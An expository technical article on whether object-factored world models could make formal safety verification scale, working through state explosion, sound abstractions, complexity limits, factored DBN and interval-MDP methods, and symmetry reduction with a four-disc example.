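# Object-Centric and Factored World Models as a Basis for Scalable Verification

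## What is an object-factored state, and why do verifiers count states?

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Engineers can write one by hand, but the term now usually means a neural network that has learned to predict from recorded experience, often video. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to try out actions in simulation before taking them. Most learned world models keep a single description of the whole scene, while an object-factored world model keeps a separate description of each object. This matters for proving that an AI system is safe, because such proofs tend to become much harder with every added object, and separate descriptions might slow that increase in difficulty.

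*World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), expresses the core of such a model as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the state s and the action a at time t. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined trajectory of any length. The state is rarely the raw image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and an influential 2018 model by Ha and Schmidhuber compressed each such image into 32. Researchers call such a compressed state a latent state, or a latent.

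### What a verifier does with a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using three components to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a weaker assurance, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

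In the simplest case, the specification is a set of unsafe states, and the verifier must show that no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters that set. If the model is stochastic, the verifier instead bounds the probability that a trajectory enters it (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*).

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, envisages agents that learn a world model of their surroundings and pass it to a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the learned model instead replaces the camera by computing the image that a controller would receive in a given position. A verification tool can then track whole sets of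 positions through the control loop, step by step.

A proof about a world model may be worthless if the model is wrong about the world, even if its predictions are good on average. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, since errors in the state, the dynamics or the later planning can all lead to an unsafe decision. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to world modelling from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would give if they worked, and places a trained black-box simulator at level 1.

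### Cutting a table into cells

In this example, four discs, A, B, C and D, sit on a table 100 cm long and 50 cm wide. A robot arm pushes one disc at a time, and the disc stops when the push ends, so the positions of the four discs fully describe the state. The safety rule is that no disc may go over the edge.

A model checker cannot visit every position, because positions are continuous and there are infinitely many. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to lay a grid over the continuous states and treat each cell as one state. One cell has a transition to another wherever the system might step from some point in the first to some point in the second. The result is a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states that stands in for the continuous one in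 the proof. With 10 cm squares, each disc on the table is in one of 50 cells.

An abstraction is sound if anything proved about it is also true of the system it represents. For Peper and colleagues, this means that the cells must include every state the system can be in, and that every step the system can take must have a matching transition. Any trajectory that ends in disaster then has a counterpart in the abstraction, so if a checker shows that no such counterpart exists, the disaster cannot happen.

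Suppose one push moves a disc between 8 and 12 cm to the right. If the disc's centre starts in the first 10 cm of the table, it will end up between 8 and 22 cm from the left edge. That range overlaps the first, second and third cells of the row, so a sound abstraction needs all three transitions. Keeping only the most likely one, to the second cell, would simplify the model but lose the guarantee that properties verified in the model hold for the real disc.

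A sound abstraction can raise false alarms. A disc in the seventh cell, between 60 and 70 cm, can get no further than 94 cm in two pushes, so it is safe. In the abstraction, the first push may put it in the ninth cell (80 to 90 cm), and a second push from the far side of that cell would carry it to 102 cm and over the edge. The abstraction doesn't record that the first push could have moved this disc no further than 82 cm, so the checker cannot certify the seventh cell. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) sorts cells into those that certainly satisfy the specification, those that certainly cannot, and those for which the abstraction is inconclusive.

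Smaller cells remove this false alarm. With squares of 5 cm, no sequence of two abstract pushes takes the disc off the table. But each disc can now be in any of 200 cells instead of 50. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) studies this trade-off in general. A single cell covering everything proves nothing, since every trajectory is possible in it, while a very fine grid is accurate but too large to compute with.

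### 200 states or 6,250,000

So far only one disc has moved. To check a rule about the whole table, an ordinary model checker works with joint states, each of which is one combination of positions for all four discs. Each disc has 50 local states, so there are 200 local states in total, but there are 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250,000 joint states. Ruling out arrangements in which two discs share a cell still leaves 5,527,200.

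This is state explosion, the exponential growth of the number of joint states with the number of components. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, state it exactly. If a system consists of components A₁ to Aₖ, the size of its description is the sum |A₁| + … + |Aₖ|, while the size of the system that a checker has to explore is of the order of the product |A₁| × … × |Aₖ|. (They count transitions as well as states, which changes the figures and leaves the pattern alone.)

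The product matters because it determines the running time. For properties in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements such as "always" and "eventually", the time to check a property grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short and models enormous, so in practice the running time depends mainly on the number of states.

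A modern computer can easily check six million states, but the number of joint states grows quickly as discs are added or the grid is refined. Ten discs have 500 local states and about 10¹⁷ joint states. For the four discs, the finer grid that removed the false alarm raises the number of local states from 200 to 800 and the number of joint states from 6.25 million to 1.6 billion.

If a verifier divides a learned latent space into cells, the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Peper and colleagues use the example of a small vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading. Dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10³ cells. Doing the same for the 32 numbers in Ha and Schmidhuber's latent would give 10³² cells.

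One way to reduce the number of states is to compress the state further. Reed and colleagues took a simulated robot whose state had 26 dimensions, 24 of them range readings, and trained a network to map it into two. They could then build a finite abstraction of the two-dimensional latent space and prove, with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, that from a little under half of its area the robot reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle. On a system with only six dimensions, a coarse grid over the original, uncompressed state took more than 3,000 seconds and established goal-reaching only for states already in the goal.

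That is a success, but for a scene with only one moving object. Four discs that move separately have eight coordinates in total. A latent with fewer than eight dimensions is still usable in principle, since Reed and colleagues handle latents too small for an exact description. But one latent point then stands for many arrangements of the discs, and the verifier must allow for everything that could follow from any of them.

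Other verifiers do not divide the state space into cells. A barrier certificate, one of the methods that Lavaei and colleagues survey, is a function of the state. A threshold on its value separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that begins in a permitted state, either with certainty or with some guaranteed probability. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) presents neural barrier certificates as a way to avoid building the finite abstraction, and so to avoid the state explosion. The number of states therefore matters for one large family of verifiers, which includes model checkers. A certificate for the table would still have to be a function of all four positions.

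### Four ways to write down a state

The discussion so far assumes we know that there are four discs and which numbers describe each one. A trained world model may not divide its state into objects this way.

The most common design is the monolithic latent, a learned state stored in one vector with no part assigned to a particular object. Moving disc A by a centimetre may change all 32 numbers in the vector. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, accepts that such a vector can be enough for prediction and control, but finds that it is hard to inspect, search or intervene on. A verifier with only this vector cannot reason about each disc separately, so it must partition the whole latent space.

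A factored state consists of several variables, each with its own transition rule. For the table, the natural choice is four variables with 50 values each. The state could also be factored by place instead of by object, using 50 variables, one per cell, that each record which disc is there, if any. A single push would then change two or more variables.

A learned code can also be split into separate variables without being factored by object. DreamerV2, a game-playing system that Zidan and colleagues describe, has a latent made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. It has the same shape as the table, with 1,024 local values and 32³² joint ones, but nothing in its design ties any variable to an object. The Dreamer systems also merge the previous code into a single recurrent vector before predicting the next one, so each variable may depend on all the others.

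Slots are an attempt to learn an object-factored state. Each slot is a vector meant to describe one object. The system in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) turns each image into an unordered set of K slots, where K is the largest number of objects the image can contain. The lack of order matters for a proof. Slot Attention, the step that sorts image features into slots, involves randomness, so the slot that describes disc B in one frame may describe disc C in the next. The system counters this by starting each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. A slot's number also doesn't indicate where its object is, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes, so that information has to come from the vector's contents.

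The last kind is the relational state, which consists of facts about objects and pairs of objects, such as "A is on B". *SCOUT* (2026), a planning system for scenes in which some objects hide others, uses both slots and relations. Each slot has seven numbers: three for the object's centre, three for its size and one for the probability that it exists. From these the system derives facts about which objects block the way to the target, which are visible and roughly where they are relative to one another. The world model predicts the slots, and the planner uses the derived facts.

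Describing a state by relations between objects can keep the number of states very small. Four discs form six pairs, and each pair either touches or doesn't, so there are at most 64 combinations. The number is this small because the description leaves out the discs' positions. Checking the rule about the table's edge would require adding a fact that mentions the edge.

### The hope, and what it depends on

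If the discs really are separate, an object-factored state might let a verifier examine the 50 cells of each disc in turn and combine the results. Its work would then grow with the 200 cells counted disc by disc, and it would not have to list all 6,250,000 combinations. Delgrange hopes for something similar on a larger scale, with agents assembling new behaviour from fragments that a verifier has already checked.

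For a learned model, this first requires each slot to hold exactly one object. If one slot blends A and B, it has to cover 2,500 combinations, while two separate slots would cover 100 states between them. If disc C is split across two slots, neither slot has its own transition rule. Some scenes may not divide cleanly into objects. Kim reports that decomposition can fail with clutter, deformable objects and fluids.

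It also depends on each object's next state being a function of few others. Kim writes the update of component i as

zⁱₜ₊₁ = Fᵢ(zⁱₜ, {zʲₜ : j ∈ N(i)}, aₜ, uₜ),

where N(i) is the set of neighbours that affect component i, a is the action and u covers any remaining influences. The components that appear on the right, i itself and its neighbours, are the parents of component i at the next step. A disc that the arm pushes across an empty stretch of table has only itself as a parent. When the arm pushes A into B, B's next cell depends on where A was. And if every disc could disturb every other in a single step, the rule for one disc alone would range over all 6,250,000 combinations, and the separate descriptions would have saved nothing.

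Clean slots and few parents may still not be enough to make verification practical, because a system with a short description can take a lot of computation to check, as Demri and colleagues show with worst-case results.

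## Does factoring make the state space add up instead of multiply?

Factoring can make the description of a system grow by addition, but the number of joint states still multiplies. Four discs, each in one of 50 cells, have 6,250,000 joint states whether an engineer records their movements in one large table or four smaller ones. A verifier benefits if it can work from the smaller tables without going through the joint states, but there is strong evidence that no fast method can do this for every factored system.

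### Four tables instead of one

The standard model here is the factored Markov decision process. At each step an agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The state consists of variables s₁ to sₙ, and the transition probability is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(s′ᵢ | parentsᵢ, a)

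Here s′ is the next state and parentsᵢ are the current values of variable i's parents. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) consists of a graph showing which variables affect which, and a probability table for each variable.

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) use a ring of computers as an example in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*. Each machine is either working or down, and its next state depends on its own current state and that of the machine before it. If nobody reboots it, a working machine stays working at the next step with probability 0.95 if the machine before it is working and 0.475 if that machine is down. Two more probabilities cover a machine that is already down. A ring of 30 machines has over a billion joint states, but 30 × 4 = 120 probabilities describe how it behaves without reboots.

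The same count works for any factored system. Suppose there are n variables with k values each, and each variable has p parents, including itself. A variable's table needs a row for each of the kᵖ combinations of parent values and a column for each of its k possible next values. Together the tables have n·kᵖ⁺¹ entries. A flat matrix, with an entry for every pair of joint states, has k²ⁿ entries. For the four discs and one action, the numbers are as follows.

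| What each disc's next cell depends on | Entries with 50 cells per disc | Entries with 200 cells per disc |
|---|---|---|
| The disc itself | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Itself and one other disc | 500,000 | 32 million |
| All four discs | 1.25 billion | 1.28 trillion |
| Flat matrix of joint states | about 3.9 × 10¹³ | about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Factoring can make the size of the description add up instead of multiply. With 50 cells and two parents per disc, a fifth disc adds 125,000 entries to the factored description, but it multiplies the size of the flat matrix by 2,500. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) states that the length of the factored description is polynomial in the number of variables as long as a constant limits how many others each one depends on. If every disc depends on every other, as a learned model allows when all its slots exchange information, the number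 of parents per disc grows with the number of discs, and the description is exponential again.

The number of parents a disc has is less obvious than the table suggests. When the arm pushes A, A may hit B directly or hit C, which then hits B. Across all possible arrangements, B's next cell can therefore depend on all four discs, although in most arrangements B stays where it is. Guestrin and colleagues use the term context-specific structure for dependencies that hold only in some situations. In their factory example, a unit that anodizes metal parts may receive them from any other unit, but when the order is for cylinders, it depends only on units with a lathe. A rule such as "if nothing reaches B, B stays put" can similarly replace most of the rows in B's table.

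The product formula also assumes that once the current state and the action are fixed, the variables change independently. This isn't true of discs in contact, because if A pushes B, the length of the push determines where both of them stop. Guestrin and colleagues allow for this with arrows inside a time step, so that B's new cell can depend on A's new cell. A verifier could leave that arrow out and still be sound, provided that it keeps every cell each disc might reach and considers all combinations of them. Some of those combinations cannot happen, so the verifier would raise more false alarms.

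### Short descriptions, long checks

A short description would be enough if an algorithm could answer a verifier's questions directly from it. Demri and colleagues studied whether such an algorithm is likely to exist for systems built from several components. The most basic question is whether the system can get from one joint state to another. When the input is the components, this question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally assume that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

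This classification may be too coarse, because it measures difficulty against the total size of the input, and in practice the components may be few and large. For example, a table may hold only four discs even if the grid is very fine. The open question is whether the difficulty comes only from the number of discs.

If a system has c components whose descriptions have total size L, searching all its joint states takes time on the order of Lᶜ. This is polynomial for any fixed c, but each added component raises the exponent. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(c) × Lᵈ, where d does not depend on c. The function f may grow very quickly, so a problem with many components can still take a long time to solve.

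The distinction matters when someone refines the grid. Doubling the number of cells per disc multiplies the joint states of ten discs by 1,024. If the running time were f(c) × L², doubling L would multiply it by four, whatever the number of discs.

Some problems that look equally hard differ in this respect. Suppose an algorithm has to find c points in a network that together touch every link (a vertex cover). It can pick any link that no chosen point touches yet and try each of its two ends, since one of them must be in the cover. After c choices it has at most 2ᶜ cases to examine, however large the network is. No comparable shortcut is known for finding c points that are all linked to each other (a clique), and complexity theorists believe there is none.

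Model checking resembles the clique problem. Demri and colleagues studied reachability, several temporal logics and tests of whether two systems behave alike, and found that none of these problems is fixed-parameter tractable unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which few expect. For the modal μ-calculus, a very expressive logic, and for bisimilarity, a strict test of whether two systems can match each other's every move, the result holds without that assumption. Determining what can happen after a given number of steps is also intractable in this sense, even with the number of steps as a second parameter.

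Demri and colleagues prove that reachability is hard by using components to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a component whose state is the symbol written there, and two further components record the machine's internal state and head position. One joint step of the components simulates one step of the machine, so a fast reachability checker could also predict what any program can do within a given number of tape squares. Limiting each component to a few parents would not prevent this. The head moves only one square at a time, so a chain of components that each interact only with their neighbours could also simulate the machine.

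Components can be hard to check even when none of them directly affects another. Suppose a motor that tilts the table replaces the arm, and the discs slide over patches of different friction without colliding. Each disc's next cell depends only on its current cell and the tilt, so p = 1. Now suppose a verifier must determine whether some sequence of tilts can bring all four discs to four marked cells at the same moment. In general, this is one of the problems Demri and colleagues show to be intractable, because a sequence that suits A may be wrong for B. The rule about the edge is much easier to check here. If any sequence of tilts is allowed, a verifier can check each disc by itself, going through 50 cells four times.

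A controller can undo that advantage if it chooses the tilt based on the positions of all four discs. Once the verifier builds that controller into the model, each disc's next cell may depend on all four positions, even though the discs don't physically affect each other.

Finding the best way to act in a factored system can be harder than checking what may happen in it. In an ordinary Markov decision process that lists every state, an algorithm can find an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) in time polynomial in the number of states. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) prove in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this task is EXP-hard for processes described by a DBN, even if the policy only has to come within a fixed amount of the best possible reward. EXP-hard problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas PSPACE-complete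 problems are only very strongly suspected to have none.

The proof starts from a small logic circuit that describes an exponentially larger one. In the decision process, an agent moves backwards through the large circuit from its output. At an OR gate the agent chooses which input to follow, and at an AND gate a coin flip decides. The agent receives a reward if it reaches an input that makes the output true. Anyone who could quickly find a nearly optimal policy could therefore quickly evaluate the large circuit. No variable's rule has more than six arguments, so the hardness doesn't come from large tables.

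The construction uses artificially large rewards. Nobody could write them out in full, and the description contains only a procedure for computing any chosen digit. Because the rewards are this large, the gap between good and bad policies exceeds any fixed error. But the probability of a safety violation lies between 0 and 1, so the result about approximation doesn't carry over directly to a verifier that estimates this probability.

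### How separate discs become entangled

A verifier that follows the discs forward in time has a related problem. Suppose that discs nearly fill their cells and that each push moves a disc two cells to the right. Disc A is in cell 1 or cell 2 of a row, with equal probability, B is in cell 4 and C is in cell 7. The arm pushes A. If A started in cell 1, it moves to cell 3 and B stays in cell 4. If A started in cell 2, it moves to cell 4 and knocks B into cell 5. The arm then pushes B, which in the second case knocks C into cell 8. Discs A, B and C are now in cells 3, 6 and 7, or in cells 4, 7 and 8.

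There are two possible arrangements, each with probability one half. Separate records for discs A, B and C would give two possible cells for each, which allows eight arrangements. These records omit the fact that A and B always have two empty cells between them.

The effect of this loss depends on the kind of proof. If the verifier only checks which arrangements are possible, treating all eight as possible is sound but may raise false alarms. If it multiplies the separate probabilities, it can underestimate a risk. For example, if the dangerous arrangement is cells 4, 7 and 8 together, its true probability is one half, but the product of the three separate probabilities is one eighth.

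Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, show how quickly such dependence spreads. They study belief states, probability distributions over the possible states of a system at a given time. In their example, a handful of sparsely connected variables start out independent. By the third time step, all the variables depend on one another, and the distribution can no longer be split into exact factors. If several variables also influence a sensor reading, this takes only two steps. The same happens in general unless the system consists of parts that never interact. For the discs, four separate distributions take 200 numbers, and an exact joint distribution takes 6,250,000.

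Boyen and Koller's remedy is to factor the distribution again after every step, as if the parts were independent, and accept the error. The errors need not pile up, because randomness in the system gradually erases old information, including old mistakes. They measure this with a mixing rate γ. Take any two starting states, work out where the system might go from each, and see how much the two distributions overlap. The smallest such overlap is γ. Each step shrinks the existing error by a factor of at least 1 − γ, while each new approximation adds at most some amount ε. The expected error can never exceed

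ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ.

The bound is weaker when the parts interact. If each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, counting itself in both cases, the rate for the whole system may be as low as (γ/r)^q. With γ = 0.4 and r = q = 2, that rate is 0.04 and the bound is 25ε. With r = q = 4, the bound rises to 10,000ε.

In practical tests on models of a water purification plant and motorway traffic, Boyen and Koller's method was orders of magnitude faster than exact calculation and lost little accuracy. It is less suited to a safety proof. A disc that nobody pushes stays where it is, so two different starting cells never lead to the same next cell, which makes the overlap zero and the error bound infinite. The bound is also an average over the observations the system might produce. Boyen and Koller warn that the error may be large after a very unlikely sequence of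 observations, and rare sequences are often the ones a safety proof has to cover.

The same difficulty arises when working backwards from future outcomes. The value function of a decision process gives the reward that the agent can expect to collect from each state onward. A table listing the probability of a later violation from each state is closely related. Guestrin and colleagues report, citing earlier work by Koller and Parr, that the value function is not guaranteed to split into small pieces even in very simple factored processes.

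This happens because each variable's parents have parents of their own. Suppose the four discs form a ring, and each disc's next cell depends on its own position and that of the disc before it. Predicting D's position one step ahead requires the positions of two discs, which gives 2,500 cases. Two steps ahead requires three discs and 125,000 cases, and three steps ahead requires all four discs and 6,250,000 cases. The tables for a single step stay small, but predicting D alone now involves every joint state. Choosing the best action complicates this further, because the best push for one disc may depend on where the others are.

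The value function may still be close to a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables. Guestrin and colleagues approximate it with a weighted sum of this kind. Finding good weights is a linear programming problem. Written out directly, it has one constraint for every joint state and action, or about 33 billion for a ring of 30 computers. They use the factored structure to replace these constraints with a much smaller set that has the same solutions, and their experiments include problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. Szita and Lőrincz repeatedly update the weights using a sample of the states instead of solving a linear program. Their method also takes polynomial time.

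Such approximations can come with an error bound. Guestrin and colleagues' method repeatedly improves a policy. When it converges, the final policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by at most 2δ/(1 − δ) times the largest one-step error in the approximate values. Here δ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With δ = 0.95, the multiplier is 38. The algorithm can calculate this bound once it has finished, but there is no guarantee beforehand that the bound will be small. Its size depends largely on the small functions in the sum, which the designer has to choose, and Szita and Lőrincz point out that there are no general guidelines for choosing them.

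### What the worst cases leave open

The hardness results are about algorithms that must work for every system of a certain kind, so a particular table of discs may be far easier than the worst case. Lusena and colleagues say of their own hardness results, which cover processes that the agent sees only partly, that existing algorithms may be both fast and nearly optimal on many such processes, but that no one can guarantee this for all of them.

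Demri and colleagues found that their reachability problems stay just as hard even if every component is deterministic, if there are only two kinds of action, or if only two components interact at any step while the rest wait. So knowing that discs only ever collide in pairs would not by itself make the problem easier.

More specific facts about a scene might be enough. If A can push B but nothing ever pushes A, a verifier can work out A's movements first. If the discs are interchangeable, it can count how many are in each cell and ignore which ones. If the safety rule concerns one disc at a time, it may be able to replace the other discs with a cautious assumption about how they could affect that disc. None of these facts follows from the number of entries in the transition tables, so a verifier has to establish them separately for each system.

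## When does factoring make the check itself cheaper?

If each variable depends on only a few others, factoring mainly saves memory. If the objects are interchangeable, or the safety rule concerns a single object, the verifier can also visit far fewer states.

### Few parents per variable

*Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) computes the probability that a continuous random system stays inside a safe region for N steps. It represents the finite abstraction as a dynamic Bayesian network from the start, which avoids building the flat matrix of joint states. One example is a chain in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of its current value and that of the variable before it, plus noise.

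The method first divides each variable's safe range into small intervals. It gives each interval a representative value and each variable one extra state for having left its range. It then finds each variable's parents. For each combination of the parents' representative values, it integrates the probability density of the variable's next value over each interval and enters the results in the variable's table.

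The safety probability then comes from working backwards. Let Vₜ(z) be the probability of staying safe from step t to the last step, starting in joint state z. At the last step it is 1 for safe states and 0 for all others. At earlier steps, a safe state has

Vₜ(z) = Σ Vₜ₊₁(z′) × ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(z′ᵢ | parentsᵢ), summing over all joint states z′,

where Tᵢ is the table for variable i. Done directly, this calculation goes through every pair of joint states, which makes k²ⁿ pairs for n variables with k values each. The sum-product algorithm gets the same answer by dealing with one variable at a time. For a chain of three variables, the steps are:

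F(z₁, z′₂, z′₃) = Σ T₁(z′₁ | z₁) Vₜ₊₁(z′₁, z′₂, z′₃), summing over z′₁

G(z₁, z₂, z′₃) = Σ T₂(z′₂ | z₁, z₂) F(z₁, z′₂, z′₃), summing over z′₂

Vₜ(z₁, z₂, z₃) = Σ T₃(z′₃ | z₂, z₃) G(z₁, z₂, z′₃), summing over z′₃

Each line produces k³ results, each a sum of k terms, so the total is 3k⁴ multiplications instead of k⁶. For a chain of n variables, the total is n·kⁿ⁺¹ instead of k²ⁿ. A chain of four discs with 50 cells each takes 1.25 billion multiplications per step instead of 39 trillion.

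The order matters because starting with z′₃ would bring in both z₂ and z₃ while removing only z′₃, leaving an intermediate result with four variables instead of three. Soudjani and colleagues use a greedy procedure to choose a good order. However, no order avoids the factor kⁿ, because V has a value for every joint state.

Replacing a whole interval with one representative value introduces an error. If the safe region is a box that the intervals cover exactly, the computed probability is wrong by at most

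N · Σᵢ Oᵢδᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the width of the widest interval for variable i, and Oᵢ measures how strongly i influences the next step. Oᵢ is the sum, over all variables j, of dᵢⱼ times the length of j's range, where dᵢⱼ is the fastest rate at which the probability density of j's next value can change as i changes. If the safe region has another shape, a second term accounts for the mismatch between the region and the cells.

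The bound requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others, and it requires a known, finite upper limit, called a Lipschitz constant, for every rate dᵢⱼ.

For the chain, Soudjani and colleagues let each variable range from −1 to 1, set all the weights to 1 and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.2. Each link has a rate of about 6.05 and adds 12.1 to the total. A chain of eight variables has 15 links, since every variable influences itself and all but the last influence the next one, so the total is about 181.5. Keeping the error below 0.2 over ten steps requires intervals no wider than 0.00011, or about 18,000 per variable. Even then, a computed safety probability of 0.95 guarantees only that the true probability is at least 0.75. Halving the standard deviation of the noise would quadruple the number of intervals needed, and without noise the bound is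 infinite.

Soudjani and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that lays a uniform grid over the whole space and stores the full matrix. Both methods must meet the same error limit.

| Variables in the chain | Stored probabilities, full matrix | Stored probabilities, DBN | Operations, full matrix | Operations, DBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 × 10⁴³ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
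| 8 | 3.5 × 10¹²⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10¹²⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁴⁰ |

Factoring accounts for only part of the difference in storage. With 18,000 intervals per variable, a full matrix for eight variables would have about 10⁶⁸ entries. The earlier method needs far more entries because its error bound grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it must use about 100 million intervals per variable.

The number of stored probabilities grows slowly for the DBN, but the number of operations still grows exponentially. From two variables onwards, each additional variable multiplies the operations by between 40,000 and 70,000. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would finish the four-variable chain in about an hour and the eight-variable chain in about 10¹⁵ years. The storage figures also leave out V, which has about 10³⁴ values for eight variables.

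### Intervals instead of an error term

An error bound that grows with the number of steps is weak for long tasks. An interval Markov decision process avoids such a bound by storing a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. These limits hold for every point in the starting cell, and the verifier uses the worst combination of probabilities within them.

Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, store these limits separately for each coordinate of the next state. For a seven-dimensional model with eight cells per dimension, this takes 2.3 gigabytes, while they estimate that a flat version would need about 70 terabytes. The separate limits also rule out some joint distributions that a flat version would have to allow. In a four-dimensional model of a building's automation system, this raised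 the guaranteed probability of staying safe by an average of 17 percentage points compared with one of the flat methods.

Running time improves much less. Checking a six-dimensional model took 360 seconds, and the seven-dimensional one took 13,904 seconds, or almost four hours. The seventh dimension gives eight times as many starting cells, each with about eight times as many possible next cells. Mathiesen and colleagues show that the time grows with the square of the number of joint states, with or without factoring, and that factoring only shrinks a logarithmic factor.

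In a benchmark where a neural network supplied the dynamics of a cart balancing a pole, the factored check was slower than the flat one. Factoring cut the time to build the abstraction from nearly twelve hours to four minutes, but raised the time to check it from under four seconds to 551 seconds. The guaranteed probability of staying safe averaged 0.004 with factoring and was lower without it, so both guarantees were weak.

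Mathiesen and colleagues also relax the assumption of independent noise by allowing a mixture of several distributions, as long as the coordinates are independent within each one. For example, when the arm pushes A into B, the final positions of both discs depend on the length of the push, but once that length is fixed, any remaining noise may be independent. The verifier can then treat short and long pushes as two distributions and assume the worst mixture of them.

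Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build a similar abstraction from recorded transitions. They don't need the equations of motion, but they do need Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, which limit how far apart two nearby starting points can end up. For each recorded transition, they compute a box containing every place another point in the same cell could have gone under the same noise. Then, along one axis at a time, they count how often the box lies entirely inside an interval and how often it only touches one. These counts give the lower and upper limits, with an overall confidence of at least 95 per cent.

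Their largest test was a robot moving on a plane, described by two positions and two velocities, each divided into 30 intervals. The factored abstraction took 3.4 gigabytes, while a flat one needed 23.6 times as much, more than fit in the computer's memory. The best result guaranteed that the robot reaches its goal with a probability of at least 86.84 per cent.

This guarantee required about 182 billion transitions, because Nazeri and colleagues used 25,000 samples for each of nine actions in each of 810,000 cells. Their formula implies that factoring reduces the number of samples needed for a given precision by only about 27 per cent in this case. The formula also lets every coordinate depend on all the others, and they leave the use of sparser dependence to future work.

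### Objects that can trade places

If the four discs are identical, the verifier only needs to record how many are in each cell.

To count the resulting states, draw each disc as a dot and put a bar between neighbouring cells. With three cells, the row ••||•• means two discs in the first cell, none in the second and two in the third. For n objects and k cells, each row has n dots and k − 1 bars, and the positions of the bars determine the whole arrangement. The number of states is therefore

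C(n + k − 1, k − 1),

the number of ways to choose k − 1 places out of n + k − 1. For the four discs this is C(53, 49) = 292,825 instead of 6,250,000. For 20 objects with two states each, such as computers that are either working or down, it is 21 instead of 1,048,576, because only the number of working computers matters.

The saving is much larger for the computers than for the discs because there are more computers and each has fewer states. Counting can merge at most n! joint states into one, the number of ways to reorder n objects. For four discs the limit is 24, however fine the grid is. With 200 cells per disc, counting reduces 1.6 billion states to 68.7 million, which is still too many for further refinement to be easy. If the number of states per object, k, stays fixed as n grows, counting leaves at most (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ states, which is polynomial in n. But for discs with 50 cells the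 exponent is 49, and ten such discs still have about 63 billion states, compared with about 10¹⁷ without counting.

Counting is valid only if both the dynamics and the property are symmetric. For the dynamics, swapping two discs before a push must have the same effect as swapping them afterwards. Actions and rules must therefore treat all discs alike, as "push a disc in cell 12" and "no disc may go over the edge" do. "Push disc A" and "disc A must stay on the table" break the symmetry because they single out A.

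Partial symmetry still reduces the number of states. If A is heavier than the others, or the rule names it, the verifier can track A separately and treat the other three as interchangeable. This gives 50 × 22,100 = 1,105,000 states. If all four discs differ, there are 6,250,000 states again.

*Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a planner called Foreplan. Foreplan looks for the best policy, which requires computing the value of every state, a problem similar to checking a safety rule. In the paper's main example, a mayor fights an epidemic by banning some of a town's n citizens from travelling, so there are 2ⁿ groups the mayor could ban. Since the citizens are alike, Foreplan only considers how many of those travelling, and how many of those staying at home, to ban.

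The state consists of the number of sick citizens, the number travelling and whether there is an epidemic. For 20 citizens this gives 21 × 21 × 2 = 882 states, while tracking each citizen separately would give 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion. The transition probabilities must include all the individual outcomes that lead to the same count. If five citizens are sick and each recovers with probability 0.1, the probability that exactly three recover is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, because there are ten ways to choose the three.

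Foreplan can count sickness and travel separately here because no rule or reward depends on both for the same citizen. If a citizen's chance of falling ill depended on whether that citizen travelled, Foreplan would have to count four types of citizen: sick travellers, healthy travellers, sick people at home and healthy people at home. For 20 citizens, the number of states would rise from 882 to 3,542.

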